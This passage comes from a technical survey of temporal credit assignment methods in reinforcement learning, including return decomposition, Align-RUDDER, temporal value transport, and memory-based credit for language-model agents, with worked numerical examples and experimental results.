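Least-squares decomposition fits the step rewards directly. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study an agent that sees which states and actions it went through but learns only the sum of their rewards. They choose the rewards r̂ that minimize

Σ ( R(τ) − Σ r̂(s(t), a(t)) )² + λ Σ r̂(s, a)²

The first sum runs over episodes, and the sum inside the brackets runs over the steps of one episode. The last term, with a small λ, penalizes large rewards. The method assumes that the return is a sum of step rewards and that each step reward depends only on the current state and action.

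One sum generally can't reveal the individual rewards behind it, and many sums may not either. In the running example, let leaving the key and finding the door shut both earn 0, and treat the apple phase as a single step that earns 10 or 0. All of the following rewards reproduce the four returns exactly:

| Reward for taking the key | Reward when the door opens | Fitted return with apples | Fitted return without apples |
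|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| 104 | −100 | 14 | 4 |

The door opens if and only if the agent took the key, so the returns determine only the sum of the two rewards. More episodes of the same kind would not help determine each reward separately.

Every row keeps the same total reward, so the choice between them doesn't matter for an agent that plans ahead without discounting. Efroni and colleagues can therefore prove that, in tasks with finitely many states and actions, the total reward their agents lose by not playing the best policy grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks to zero. But a discounting TD agent gains a great deal from the second row and nothing from the first, which is the original task.

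The fit therefore can't determine which row is chosen. In Efroni and colleagues' method, the penalty on large rewards determines it. As λ approaches zero, the solution gives 3.33 for taking the key and 1.33 for leaving it, and the same two amounts again at the door. Half of the key's benefit therefore moves to the key step, and half stays at the door, 100 steps later. If each apple state also shows the key, the penalty spreads the benefit over all of those states, leaving less than a tenth of a point at the key step. Unlike least squares, RUDDER favors early credit, because it assigns reward at the first step that changes the prediction.

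### Fitting the return from a few steps

Evaluating the loss for one episode of 1,000 steps means running the reward network 1,000 times to learn from a single number. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, sample K of the T steps at random and scale up their sum. The loss for an episode becomes

( R(τ) − (T/K) Σ r̂(s(t), a(t)) )²

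where the sum runs over the sampled steps only. The assumption of a sum of step rewards remains, but now a small sample of steps must also be enough to estimate the total.

Sampling does more than save computation. Ren and colleagues prove that, on average, this loss equals the full least-squares loss plus a penalty:

T² × (variance of r̂ within the episode) × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

The penalty in randomized return decomposition (RRD) favors smooth rewards. When K = T, the penalty vanishes, leaving ordinary least squares. When K = 1 and all episodes have the same length, the best solution is IRCR's average divided by T. Varying K therefore moves RRD between least squares and IRCR.

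Smoothness suits a task in which every step contributes a little, but not one with a single decisive step. Suppose one step in 1,000 decides the return, the agent gets it right in half of its episodes, and the other steps look the same either way. With K = 64, Ren and colleagues' default, minimizing the loss gives that step only about 3% of its true reward, so the key's 4 points would shrink to about 0.13.

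### Cutting the episode in two

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, bring back a recurrent network, which assigns a reward F to any stretch of an episode. They cut each episode at a random step c and train the network so that its two parts account for the return:

( F(steps before c) + F(steps from c onward) − R(τ) )²

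A second network then learns a reward for each state and action by fitting the difference F(first t + 1 steps) − F(first t steps). These differences resemble RUDDER's, but they depend on the whole history, and the second network averages over the histories that lead to the same state.

Lin and colleagues still assume that the return is a sum of step rewards, though F can be any function of a stretch. They prove that the new rewards keep the expected return and nearly the same optimal policy if the fit is good. But the ambiguity remains. If we cut the running example after the key step, the second part still shows whether the door opened, so the loss can't determine which part should get the 4 points.

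Lin and colleagues tried six settings for the number of cuts on four simulated robots, and one or five cuts worked best. The method failed with no cuts, because the network then only fits the total return and nothing forces it to divide the credit. It also failed with a cut at every step, which turns it into least squares and loses its memory of earlier steps. Removing the second network hurt performance on all four robots.

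### Results on episodic MuJoCo

Most of this work uses the same test, an episodic version of tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In these tasks, simulated robots learn to run, hop or stand up, normally with a reward at every step. The episodic version withholds these rewards and gives their sum at the last step, usually after up to 1,000 steps.

Standard algorithms fail almost completely here. Gangwani and colleagues tested SAC and TD3, which both learn action values by TD. The table gives mean scores over five random seeds.

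| Method | Hopper | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with 10-step returns | 626 | −42 |
| SAC with λ-returns (λ = 0.9) | 566 | −112 |
| TD3 | 235 | −123 |
| TD3 with IRCR | 2,981 | 6,844 |

The λ-return is a weighted mix of n-step returns of all lengths. Neither n-step returns nor λ-returns fixed SAC's poor performance, and other settings of n and λ did no better. In a separate task, a robot arm inserts a peg into a hole. Random actions scored 90 on this task, SAC with the original reward at the end of the episode scored 104, and SAC with IRCR scored 160.

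Ren and colleagues ran the same kind of test with 30 runs per method. RRD generally learned faster than IRCR and RUDDER and usually ended with a better policy than IRCR. RRD did worse on most robots without the smoothness penalty, so both the penalty and the reduced computation contribute to the result. They also tested four Atari games with the score withheld until the end. RRD beat all its competitors in three, and IRCR won in Road Runner.

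Lin and colleagues later compared their method with RUDDER, IRCR and RRD on seven robots, with five seeds each. It beat RUDDER on all seven and learned faster than IRCR and RRD on most, but it was slightly behind both at standing up a humanoid. Lin and colleagues say that the results don't show overwhelming superiority.

These results are strong evidence that the methods can recover a hidden stream of rewards. The robots earn most of their reward for moving forward, and both Ren and colleagues and Lin and colleagues show that their learned rewards rise with the distance covered in a step. But once a method has recovered such a reward, only the ordinary MuJoCo task remains, and SAC can already solve it. No single early action in these tasks decides the outcome hundreds of steps later, so RUDDER's poor results are weak evidence of how the methods would compare on Key-to-Door.

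### Rewards that depend on combinations

Additive rewards cannot represent the return when the value of one action depends on another. In an example from Gangwani and colleagues, an agent chooses A or B and then C or D. The return is 3 for A followed by D and 1 for every other pair. No step rewards can add up to these returns. If they did, the returns of AC and BD would have the same sum as those of AD and BC, but the sums are 2 and 4.

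In this case the averages still favor A and D, so IRCR finds the best policy. But it can easily fail, for example if both episodes that start with B return 2.5. If the agent then tries all four combinations equally often, A averages 2 and B averages 2.5, so both IRCR and the least-squares fit prefer B, even though the best episode starts with A. As the agent learns to choose D, new episodes with A will return 3 and the estimate will improve, but old episodes in the buffer slow this down. A state that recorded the first choice would solve the problem, because D after A could then have its own reward.

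The alternative is to let the reward for step t depend on everything up to that step. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2019) does this with a transformer, whose self-attention computes a weight for each earlier step and combines the steps using those weights. The loss is again the squared difference between the return and the sum of the rewards, but the reward for D can now be high after A and low after B.

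A poor fit would bias the policy gradient, so Liu and colleagues add the leftover return, R(τ) minus the predicted total, to the credit of every action. The gradient is then correct on average however bad the network is. With this correction, an action's credit is the actual return minus the rewards predicted for earlier steps. Nothing is subtracted for the first action, so in the running example the decision about the key would get the full return as its credit, apples included, as with plain Monte Carlo. The correction thus removes the bias but brings back the noise that decomposition was meant to remove. Gangwani and colleagues compared the transformer with IRCR on the episodic MuJoCo tasks for which they had Liu and colleagues' results, and the transformer learned much more slowly.

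Attention can also help transfer credit assignment from one task to another. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes SECRET, a 2019 method by Ferret and colleagues. SECRET trains a separate model to predict only the sign of the reward. When the agent learns a new task, SECRET uses the model's attention weights to add reward at the steps that mattered for the prediction. This reward shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

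Other methods learn a causal structure. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues proposed a method that treats the step rewards as hidden causes of the return and learns which parts of the state and action influence them. The policy can then ignore the rest of the state. This narrows the set of step rewards that fit the observed returns, but the method still assumes that the step rewards sum to the return.

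### Luck and rare success

Suppose an agent with the key receives a reward of 8 or 0 at the door, decided by a coin toss. With enough episodes, a least-squares fit estimates the average reward of 4. With few episodes, a flexible network can fit a lucky return exactly by assigning the extra reward to any state that occurred only in that episode. In continuous tasks such as those in MuJoCo, almost every state occurs only once, and there may be a thousand steps for each return. Ren and colleagues call the problem ill-posed for this reason, and their smoothness penalty limits this overfitting. IRCR's version for large tasks gives each step the return of its own episode, without separating luck from skill, and relies on the value network to average over similar states.

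Return decomposition is harder when success is rare. If one episode in a thousand succeeds, almost anything that happened in it could explain the return. The MuJoCo results don't test this case, because every episode there gives a useful return.

### Align-RUDDER: learning from a few demonstrations

*Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) starts from a handful of successful demonstrations. An LSTM can't learn much from so few examples, so *Align-RUDDER* replaces it with sequence alignment, which biologists use to find the parts that related proteins have in common. The method assumes that successful episodes share the same important events in the same order, even if they differ in between.

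The method has five steps:

1. Group the changes between successive states into clusters, and treat each cluster as an event. An episode becomes a sequence of events, like a protein written in letters.
2. Set the scores for matching events. A match scores 1/p, where p is the event's share of all events in the demonstrations, and a mismatch usually scores slightly below zero.
3. Align the demonstrations so that the sum of the scores is as high as possible, leaving gaps where necessary.
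4. Turn the alignment into a profile, which scores each event at each position.
5. Compare a new episode with the profile after every step. The reward is the change in its score, scaled to match the returns of the demonstrations.

A final correction keeps the total return unchanged, as in RUDDER. The 1/p rule gives rarer events higher scores, so in an episode with one key and a hundred apples, matching the key scores a hundred times as much as matching an apple.

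Patil and colleagues first compared alignment with an LSTM on a small task with a key and a chest. They trained both on 2, 5 or 10 episodes and counted how often an important step received more than the average reward. Alignment detected 96% of the important steps, and the LSTM detected 46%. They then tested Align-RUDDER in two grid worlds, one with four rooms and one with eight. With ten or fewer demonstrations, it needed significantly fewer episodes than all its competitors, including RUDDER, to reach 80% of the demonstrators' return.

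The hardest test was to mine a diamond in the video game Minecraft, with a reward only for the diamond. From the ten shortest successful human games, the method extracted 31 subtasks, such as collecting wood. A separate agent learned each one, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The complete system got a diamond in 0.1% of attempts. If the subtasks were equally hard, that would mean an 80% success rate on each. At 50% each, the chance of a diamond would be less than one in a billion. Patil and colleagues knew of no earlier pure learning method that had mined one. Imitation and the division into subtasks contributed much to this result, along with the redistributed reward.

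Alignment fails when the demonstrations follow different strategies, because they have no common events to align. It also needs a small vocabulary of about 20 events. With many more, a good alignment cannot be distinguished from a chance one, and merging events to shrink the vocabulary may hide the ones that matter. In the worst case, the final correction moves the reward back to the end of the episode, so the agent still has to learn from a delayed reward.

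### Asking a language model for the cause

All of these methods must find the causes of a reward in the agent's own data or in demonstrations. A language model may already encode those causes. LaRe, a 2025 method by Qu and colleagues, improves the inputs to return decomposition by using a language model to decide which features of an episode are relevant to reward. It then trains a decoder that maps these features to the return.

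*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, October 2026) went further and dropped the fitting. Its explanatory world model is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reads an episode and lists the earlier events that plausibly contributed to each outcome, with a weight for each event. A simple program then moves the reward to these events in proportion to their weights. It can repeat the process for each event, moving reward back along a chain of causes, without ever changing the total. In the running example, the model would presumably name the key as the cause of the open door, so the 4 points would move to the key after a single episode, and the apples would add no noise.

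One episode of Crafter, a survival game with a technology tree, shows the second stage. The agent gathered wood, made a wooden sword and mined stone, and received 4 points at the end. The first stage moved the points to these three achievements. The second moved some of them to placing a table and making a pickaxe, which were necessary for mining stone but had received no points until then.

Corcoll and colleagues trained agents on Crafter, giving the whole reward at the end of each episode and capping episodes at 150 to 1,000 steps. PPO alone scored little better than random play at every length. LaRe and the new method scored close to each other at 150 steps, but at 1,000 the new method scored about twice as high as LaRe. In WordCraft, where the agent combines items into new ones, all methods solved the tasks that needed two combinations. On tasks that needed three, only the explanatory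 model came close to an oracle that knew the true recipes.

We would expect the widening gap on Crafter if the method shortens the delay. But Crafter's rules are largely common sense, and WordCraft takes its recipes from a published game, so the language model could draw on knowledge that PPO lacked. In a task with unfamiliar rules, the language model might give confident but wrong explanations. Moving the reward to the wrong event wouldn't change the best undiscounted policy, but it could slow learning.

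### Training language models themselves

Reinforcement learning for language models often gives one reward for a long answer or a long series of tool calls. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples several answers to the same question and gives every token in an answer the same credit, based on how that answer's reward compares with those of the others. This again splits credit equally across steps, and several methods try to refine the split.

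*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* redistributes the reward by attention and, unlike most earlier methods, doesn't have to train another predictive model. Corcoll and colleagues used their explanations to fine-tune Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to predict which videos a user would like. The explainer distributed credit for whether the user later came back over at most five videos in the user's history, and examples with more credit counted more in training. The best version raised the AUC, the chance that the model scores a liked video above a skipped one, by 1.99 percentage points over unweighted training. However, it barely improved measures of the top recommendations, and LaRe did better on those.

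In *TAMTRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to read documents too long to process at once. The model reads one chunk per turn and updates a written memory, but only the final answer earns a reward. To score each turn, they give the same model a version of the chunk without the irrelevant passages and measure the probability it then assigns to the memory it wrote. The reward for the turn is this score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, if the final answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong. The method beat strong baselines on seven benchmarks with models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The method doesn't preserve the total reward, so RUDDER's guarantee doesn't apply, and a good update earns no reward if a later turn makes the answer wrong. It also needs training documents with the relevant passages marked.

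The measured gains over equal credit can be small. *Self-Credit* (2026) presents a credit assignment method for language-model agents on long tasks. In one test, a 32-billion-parameter model was trained on long tasks and then evaluated on shorter question-answering tasks with a search tool. It averaged 46.6% across four benchmarks with Self-Credit, against 45.4% with GRPO, which gives every step in an attempt equal credit.

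## Temporal value transport: crediting the moments an agent recalls

Temporal value transport (TVT) uses an agent's memory to decide which earlier steps deserve credit. Suppose the agent stands at the door and recalls taking the key. If this memory helps it predict the reward at the door, taking the key probably mattered, so the algorithm adds part of the predicted value to the reward of that earlier step. Rewards from the apples in between do not affect this added credit. Hung and colleagues motivate the method by calculating how much damage such distractor rewards do.

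### Why distractor rewards ruin the policy gradient

In Key-to-Door, the apples' effect on the policy gradient for the first phase cancels only over many episodes. In a single episode, the gradient reinforces or discourages everything the agent did in that phase according to how many apples it collected afterward.

Hung and colleagues express this as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the squared length of the average gradient divided by the gradient's variance between episodes. Without discounting, it is approximately

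SNR ≈ ‖E[Δθ]‖² / ( Var[apples] × C(θ) + Var[Δθ without apples] )

Δθ is the policy change for the first phase, computed from one episode. Var[apples] is the variance of the total apple reward, and C(θ) depends on the policy but not on any reward. The apple rewards cancel on average, so they don't appear in the numerator, but their variance adds to the noise in the denominator. Once that variance is large, doubling it halves the ratio. The length of the delay doesn't appear in the formula. The derivation assumes that the first phase gives no reward and that the agent's behavior there doesn't affect how well it collects apples.

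The formula is exact in the running example. A single parameter sets the probability of taking the key through a logistic function, and this probability starts at one half. The four kinds of episode then give gradients of 3.5, −1.5, −1.5 and 3.5. Their average is 1, which correctly pushes the policy toward taking the key, but half of the episodes push it the wrong way. The reward from the apples has a variance of 25 and C(θ) is 0.25, so the noise is 6.25 and the ratio is 0.16. Without apples, every episode would give a gradient of exactly 1.

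Averaging over n episodes multiplies the ratio by n. With 25 episodes it reaches 4, which agrees with the earlier count for the Monte Carlo estimate. Hung and colleagues point out that averaging only postpones the problem, because for any given number of episodes, a large enough distractor variance will still hide the signal. Their own tasks are much noisier than the running example. The apple room has 120 squares, each with a 0.3 probability of holding an apple worth 5 points. An agent that collects every apple earns 180 points on average with a variance of 630, while the final phase usually gives at most 10 points.

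TVT discounts heavily, with γ = 0.96, to suppress this noise, and takes the delayed reward around the distractor phase by another route.

### An agent that stores and recalls moments

Temporal value transport uses the Reconstructive Memory Agent (RMA). At every step, its networks compress the camera image, the previous action, the previous reward and whatever the agent has just recalled into a list of 200 numbers. The agent writes this list to a new row of its memory, so the memory holds one row for each step of the episode.

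The agent reads by content, which means that it looks for rows that resemble a query. An LSTM produces three queries at each step, each with a positive number β called the read strength. For each query, the agent computes its similarity c(t) to every stored row t, keeps the 50 best matches and gives them weights that add up to 1:

w(t) = exp(β c(t)) / Σ exp(β c(j))

The sum runs over the 50 matches. The agent recalls the average of these rows, weighted by w. A higher read strength concentrates the weight on the best match. If one row matches perfectly and the other 49 have a similarity of zero, a strength of 2 gives the matching row 13% of the weight, and a strength of 5.3 gives it 80%.

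The agent learns what to query by training to predict value and choose actions, without labels for which memories matter. But a query can only find what the agent has stored, and the first phase gives no reward that would train the networks to record details such as the color of a square on the wall. Hung and colleagues therefore add a decoder that is trained to reconstruct the image, the action and the reward from the 200 numbers. This provides a training signal at every step, so the agent stores details before it needs them.

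The Passive Visual Match task tests the memory by itself. The agent starts in front of a colored square and sees it for 5 seconds without having to act. It then collects apples during a 30-second distractor phase and finally chooses among four colored squares. The square it saw earlier is worth 10 points and the others are worth 1, so guessing earns 3.25 on average. The RMA learned to choose correctly. An agent with the same memory but no decoder did worse, and an LSTM without the external memory stayed at about chance. As the final phase began, the RMA's memory reads concentrated on the first few steps of the episode, when it had been facing the square. It needed roughly the same number of episodes to learn the task for distractor phases of 0 to 60 seconds.

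This task needs memory but no long-range credit assignment, because the only decision that matters comes just before the reward. The RMA solved it even with γ = 0.96. If the agent has to find the square first, a good memory is no longer enough. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* also separates memory from credit assignment in other architectures. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) cites that paper's finding that transformers improve long-term memory but not long-range credit assignment.

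### The algorithm

TVT changes the rewards after an episode has ended and before the agent learns from it:

1. Record the reward and the predicted value at every step of the episode, along with the strength and the weights of every read.
2. Ignore reads of recent memories. If the row with the most weight is less than 1/(1 − γ) steps old, set the read strength to zero. With γ = 0.96, this is 25 steps.
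3. Find each stretch of steps in which the read strength stays at or above a threshold, which Hung and colleagues set to 2. The step with the highest strength in the stretch, t′, becomes a splice event, a strong memory read that sends value back to the moment recalled.
4. For every step t more than 1/(1 − γ) steps before t′, change the reward to r(t) + α w(t) V(t′ + 1).
5. Train the policy and the value function on the changed rewards in the usual way.

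In step 4, w(t) is the weight that the read at t′ gave to the memory of step t, V is the agent's value prediction, and α is a factor that Hung and colleagues set to 0.9. They use the prediction at t′ + 1 because it is the first one that includes what the agent has just recalled. (A displayed equation in the paper has the time condition of step 4 the wrong way round, but the text and the pseudocode have it right.)

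The 25-step limit leaves short delays to ordinary TD, which handles them well. Because step 3 picks one event per stretch, an agent that keeps recalling the same moment for several steps sends value back only once. The three queries work independently, though, and if each triggers a splice event, their contributions add up. A very small penalty on read strengths above the threshold discourages needless events.

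TVT therefore replaces only the long part of the chain of Bellman backups. After TVT moves value to the moment the agent recalls, TD with γ = 0.96 still has to spread it over the preceding steps, so that the agent learns to walk towards the key as well as pick it up.

### Transport in the running example

Suppose nothing in the apple phase or at the door shows whether the agent has the key, so it has to consult its memory to predict the door's reward. The predicted value is 4 if it took the key and 0 if it didn't. With α = 0.9 and a read weight of 0.8 on the first step, taking the key earns an extra

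0.9 × 0.8 × 4 = 2.88

and leaving it earns nothing extra. The gap is smaller than the true difference of 4, but about forty times the 0.07 that discounting leaves. The apples add no noise to it, because the value at the door covers only rewards that are still to come.

If the image at the door showed the key in the agent's hand, the agent could predict the reward from the image alone. It would not need to recall the first room, and perhaps no splice event would occur. This is a form of explaining away, the problem RUDDER has with states that record the past.

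A second weakness appears if the door room also gives a fixed 10 points, whatever the agent did earlier. The value there is then 14 with the key and 10 without it. Hung and colleagues don't discuss this case, and the figures below come from a separate calculation using their rule.

| First action | Value at the door | Read weight | Added to the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key taken | 14 | 0.8 | 10.08 |
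| Key left | 10 | 0.8 | 7.20 |
| Key taken, weaker read | 14 | 0.4 | 5.04 |

With equal read weights, the gap is still 2.88 in favor of the key. But if the agent reads the memory of taking the key with a weight of only 0.4, taking it earns 5.04 and leaving it earns 7.2, so the agent learns to leave the key. This happens whenever the weight for taking the key falls below about 0.57. Subtracting a baseline at the first step doesn't help, since the baseline is the same for both actions.

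This happens because TVT sends back the whole value of the later situation, including the part that the earlier action didn't affect. That part cancels only if the agent attends equally to both kinds of memory, which its training doesn't require. The agent might well read one memory less sharply than the other, for example if taking the key leaves a vivid image spread over several steps while an uneventful walk through the room doesn't.

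### Experiments on finding information

Hung and colleagues compared four agents on simulated 3D tasks: the RMA with TVT, the RMA alone, a memory agent without the decoder, and a plain LSTM agent. Each ran five times per task. The first two differ only in the transport step, so any gap in their performance measures its effect.

In Active Visual Match, the colored square is somewhere in two connected rooms, and the agent has 5 seconds to find it. The 30-second apple phase and the choice among four squares follow as before. With the full apple reward, which had a variance of 630, only the agent with TVT learned to look for the square. The RMA with γ = 0.96 scored about 4.5 in the final phase, against 3.25 for guessing. If it always chose correctly after seeing the square, it must have come across the square by accident in about one episode in five.

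The RMA could learn the same task when the apples gave no reward, if its discount factor was close to 1. When each apple gave 1 point, it learned slowly with γ = 0.998. The agent with TVT learned faster with apples worth 5 points than any RMA did without distractor rewards. It also succeeded with a distractor phase of 60 seconds. These comparisons fit the signal-to-noise formula, since the delay is 30 seconds with or without apple rewards and only the noise differs.

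The order of events during training also supports the explanation. The strongest reads crossed the threshold early, before the agent was reliably earning the final reward, and the searching behavior followed. The most heavily weighted memories came from moments when the agent was facing the square. After training, the predicted value in the first phase exceeded the discounted rewards that followed, as it should if the agent had learned to predict transported rewards.

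Latent Information Acquisition requires a more varied search. The first room contains three unfamiliar objects, and touching one triggers a brief green or red signal. After the apples, the objects reappear in new positions. Touching a green object then adds 20 points, and touching a red one subtracts 10. An agent that touches everything in this last phase earns 15 points on average, and one that touches only green objects earns 30. The agents without TVT touched everything and scored about 15. The agent with TVT did well, and it learned to sweep the first room, usually touching all three objects. The RMA kept walking into the same corner of that room and touched about one object.

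### Experiments on causing a later event

In Key-to-Door, the agent needs no information from the first phase to choose its actions at the door, because walking to the door is the right move either way. It still has to recall the first phase to predict whether it will receive the door's 10 points. Hung and colleagues explain that the agent sometimes picks up the key by chance, then learns to recall this at the door because it improves the value prediction. Each such recall sends value back to the steps that led to the key. The agent with TVT learned to fetch the key, but the other three did not do so reliably.

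On the same episodes, the return TVT used for training in the first phase had nearly a hundred times less variance than the full undiscounted return. The value prediction was most sensitive to the pixels that showed the key. Changing the key's color from black to blue made no difference, so the agent wasn't simply matching the key's appearance to the door's.

Even the LSTM agent could learn to fetch the key when the apple reward varied little, so the memory itself wasn't the deciding factor. To change only the variance, Hung and colleagues raised the reward per apple from 1 to 10 and proportionally lowered the probability that each apple gave a reward. This raised the variance from about 25 to about 360 and left the mean unchanged. Another experiment compared a fixed number of apples with a random number that had the same mean. Both slowed learning while the agent was still working out how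 to collect apples, but only the random number continued to interfere afterwards.

The Two Negative Keys task tests whether TVT works when every outcome has a negative reward. The agent can take a red key, which leads to a reward of −1, a blue key, which leads to −10, or neither, which leads to −20. The agent with TVT learned to take the red key, even though the transported value was negative.

Key-to-Door-to-Match has two delays in sequence. The agent fetches a key, collects apples for 15 seconds, uses the key to open a door and see a colored square, collects apples for another 15 seconds, and chooses the matching square. Only the agent with TVT solved the task reliably. The others performed at chance in the final choice, except that the RMA chose correctly when it happened to pick up the key.

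The result depends on moving value back in two stages. Recalling the colored square sends value from the final choice to the middle phase, which raises the predicted value there. Recalling the key then sends part of this higher value to the first phase. The factor α applies at each stage, so at most 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the final value reaches the key through one query. The learned values rose by similar amounts in the first and middle phases, as expected with a factor near 1.

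### Where transport hurt

An agent may also recall distant moments that had no effect on the reward, and TVT then sends value to the wrong steps. Hung and colleagues checked for this on three existing tasks that involve memory but suit ordinary discounted learning. TVT made no difference when the agent had to collect mushrooms in a natural landscape. It slightly lowered the final score when the agent had to return repeatedly to a goal in a maze. When the agent had to learn which direction goes with which picture, TVT slowed learning and lowered the final score, though the agent still beat every competitor except the RMA without TVT.

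These drawbacks are small compared with the gains on the delayed tasks. But we can't tell from three control tasks how often harmful recalls would occur elsewhere, and Hung and colleagues built the delayed tasks for the purpose and call them contrived. In each delayed task, a stretch in which nothing relevant happens separates an early phase from a late one, which is the situation TVT handles best.

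In tests on Atari games, TVT improved results in one. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent must find a long sequence of actions before it sees any reward, the transport mechanism never triggered because the agent had not received a reward and so had no value to send back.

### Objections

The threshold, the 25-step limit and the factor α are practical choices, and no theorem guarantees that the resulting rewards are correct. Hung and colleagues concede that the algorithm is heuristic and biases the objective when a task needs only short-term credit. They expect later methods to improve on it, perhaps without bias, and expect the principle of storing, recalling and revaluing past events to last. Their robustness tests varied the reading and threshold mechanisms, which addresses the concern that one lucky setting produced the results, but not the bias.

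RUDDER's guarantee doesn't apply to TVT, because TVT adds to the original reward. In the running example, all three queries could recall the key with a weight of 0.8, which would add 8.64 points for a door that gives 4. If taking the key carried a 5-point penalty, the best policy would be to leave it, but the agent would learn to take it. Smaller errors matter only when the options are close in value. In all the delayed tasks above, the early action that leads to the later reward carries no penalty, so the experiments don't test for this problem.

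Raposo and colleagues raise a different objection. TVT has no model of how much each earlier state contributed to a reward, so they argue that it can't handle states that only partly predict a distant reward. Their example is a game in which the agent tries to catch 20 balls and receives one point per catch, all at the end. If it catches 7 and attends equally to all 20 attempts, each attempt receives 0.9 × 7/20, or about 0.3 points, whether it was a catch or a miss. Attention doesn't fix this, because a miss is just as useful as a catch for predicting the total.

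The agent still gets some signal, because one more catch raises the total and therefore the credit of every attempt. But it then learns from the overall score, as with a Monte Carlo estimate, and the other 19 attempts add noise. Raposo and colleagues instead propose synthetic returns, which fit a separate contribution for each state.

They also point out that the moment recalled and the moment of recall must lie in the same unroll, the segment of experience the agent trains on at one time. Otherwise the algorithm can't reach the earlier reward it needs to change. Hung and colleagues meet this condition by training on whole episodes in all the delayed tasks, which last well under two minutes. On the control tasks they used segments of 200 steps, which would be too short for TVT to connect a key and a door separated by 450 steps of collecting apples. Raposo and colleagues think TVT would be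 difficult or impossible to apply to very long delays, such as those in the Atari game Skiing. A larger computer would raise the limit, but longer episodes take more memory to store and more computation to train on.

### Sending back only the difference

Sending back only the part of the value that the earlier moment made possible would solve the problem with the fixed 10 points. Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026) propose this for observations in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, and call TVT the closest method to their setting. They credit an observation with its value of information, which is how much better a later decision is with the observation than without it.

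In Active Visual Match, an agent that has seen the square earns 10 in the final phase, and one that hasn't earns 3.25 on average. The value of seeing it is therefore the difference, 6.75, whereas TVT would credit that moment with a share of the full 10. Any extra reward that doesn't depend on the choice would cancel in the subtraction. To estimate the value without the observation, Strauss and colleagues would hide the observation in recorded episodes and predict the outcome again, so the agent wouldn't need separate episodes in which it failed to look.

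They also use the result differently. They add it to the return the agent could expect without the observation, rather than to the reward, and use the sum as a minimum for the TD target of the action that led to the observation. Strauss and colleagues prove that, with exact quantities, this minimum never exceeds the action's optimal value. The method therefore avoids the kind of excess credit that TVT allows.

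The proof's minimum is discounted over the whole delay. With γ = 0.96 and a 30-second distractor phase, it would be almost zero, so the method needs a discount factor near 1. The proof also covers only actions that gather information, such as looking for the square, and not actions that change what happens later, such as taking a key. Strauss and colleagues haven't yet implemented the credit rule, and their pilot experiment tests only a way of finding memories. They also warn that errors in the estimates could push the minimum too high.

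### Retrieval and credit in language-model agents

Most other methods from 2026 that tie credit to retrieval are for language-model agents. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* comes closest to TVT in form. Its language-model version trains an agent on AppWorld, a set of tasks that require many calls to simulated apps. The algorithm bookmarks every turn in which the agent changes something in an app. At the end, it compares the text of the last output with the text each bookmarked turn produced, and gives more weight in training to the six most similar turns.

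The agent solved 45.8% of tasks at the last training step, against 35.4% when every turn received equal credit. But each figure comes from a single run, and with 48 attempts per step the difference is five tasks, which chance could easily produce. The retrieval is also cruder than TVT's because it compares word counts and doesn't learn what to look for, so a turn can receive credit for sharing vocabulary with the final output. The paper's comparison on a small repair task is statistically firmer. The method needed 1,532 episodes on average to solve it, and RUDDER needed 3,327. But that version of the method uses no similarity retrieval, so the comparison doesn't test whether recall is a good guide to credit.

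Other agents keep written notes from earlier tasks and need a way to determine which notes deserve credit for a later success. *MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and learns a value for each note. When the agent writes a new note after a task, MemQ records the notes retrieved for that task as the new note's parents. When a later task succeeds or fails, MemQ applies the full update to the notes retrieved for it. It multiplies the update by γλ for their parents, by (γλ)² for their grandparents, and so on.

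This is TD with eligibility traces, except that the trace decays with each link between notes instead of each time step. A note from 500 tasks ago is only one link away if the agent used it to write a note it has just retrieved. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, which worked well on a data-science benchmark, that older note receives 45% of the update, and a note two links away receives about 20%. If the trace decayed with the same λ at each time step, it would be practically zero after 500 steps.

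Across five benchmarks of coding, tool use and similar work, MemQ solved an average of 56.2% of new tasks, compared with 53.7% for the best competitor. Turning off the credit to earlier notes lowered the score by 4.4 to 8.6 percentage points on the three benchmarks where Liao and colleagues tested it. This is fairly direct evidence that the links help. On multiple-choice questions, where notes about procedures are less useful, MemQ led the best competitor by less than one point.

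A link in MemQ shows only that the agent retrieved a note, not that the note helped. Notes retrieved together also share the same outcome, which brings back the problem of partial causes. *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own method, which scores each memory by the average reward of the tasks in which the agent retrieved it. *CoEvo-Mem* (2026) uses a language model to score each retrieved memory separately given the final reward, then passes credit backward along links between memories. Where several paths lead to the same memory, it takes the largest contribution, so a memory doesn't gain credit merely by having many links.

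Two further methods compare outcomes from a common starting point. *Memory-R2* (2026) reruns part of a long task several times from the same stored memory, so that no attempt looks better only because it began with better notes. *HiMPO* (2026) credits each change to the memory by comparing the new version with the one before it. Like value of information, both methods measure a difference, so they avoid crediting a memory with rewards the agent would have earned anyway. The reruns in *Memory-R2* take extra computation and need a task that can restart from the middle, which is possible in a simulator but usually not in a live conversation.

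Weighting credit by recall is not yet routine, even for agents that already store their intermediate findings. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) trains agents that split a long job into episodes and save verified facts between them. It lists as future work a scheme that credits each episode by how heavily later episodes use its facts.

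## Synthetic returns: predicting later rewards from earlier states

In the ball-catching game, temporal value transport can give a miss as much credit as a catch. A regression that predicts the final score by adding up one number for each past state can tell them apart, because it predicts best when catches have higher numbers than misses.

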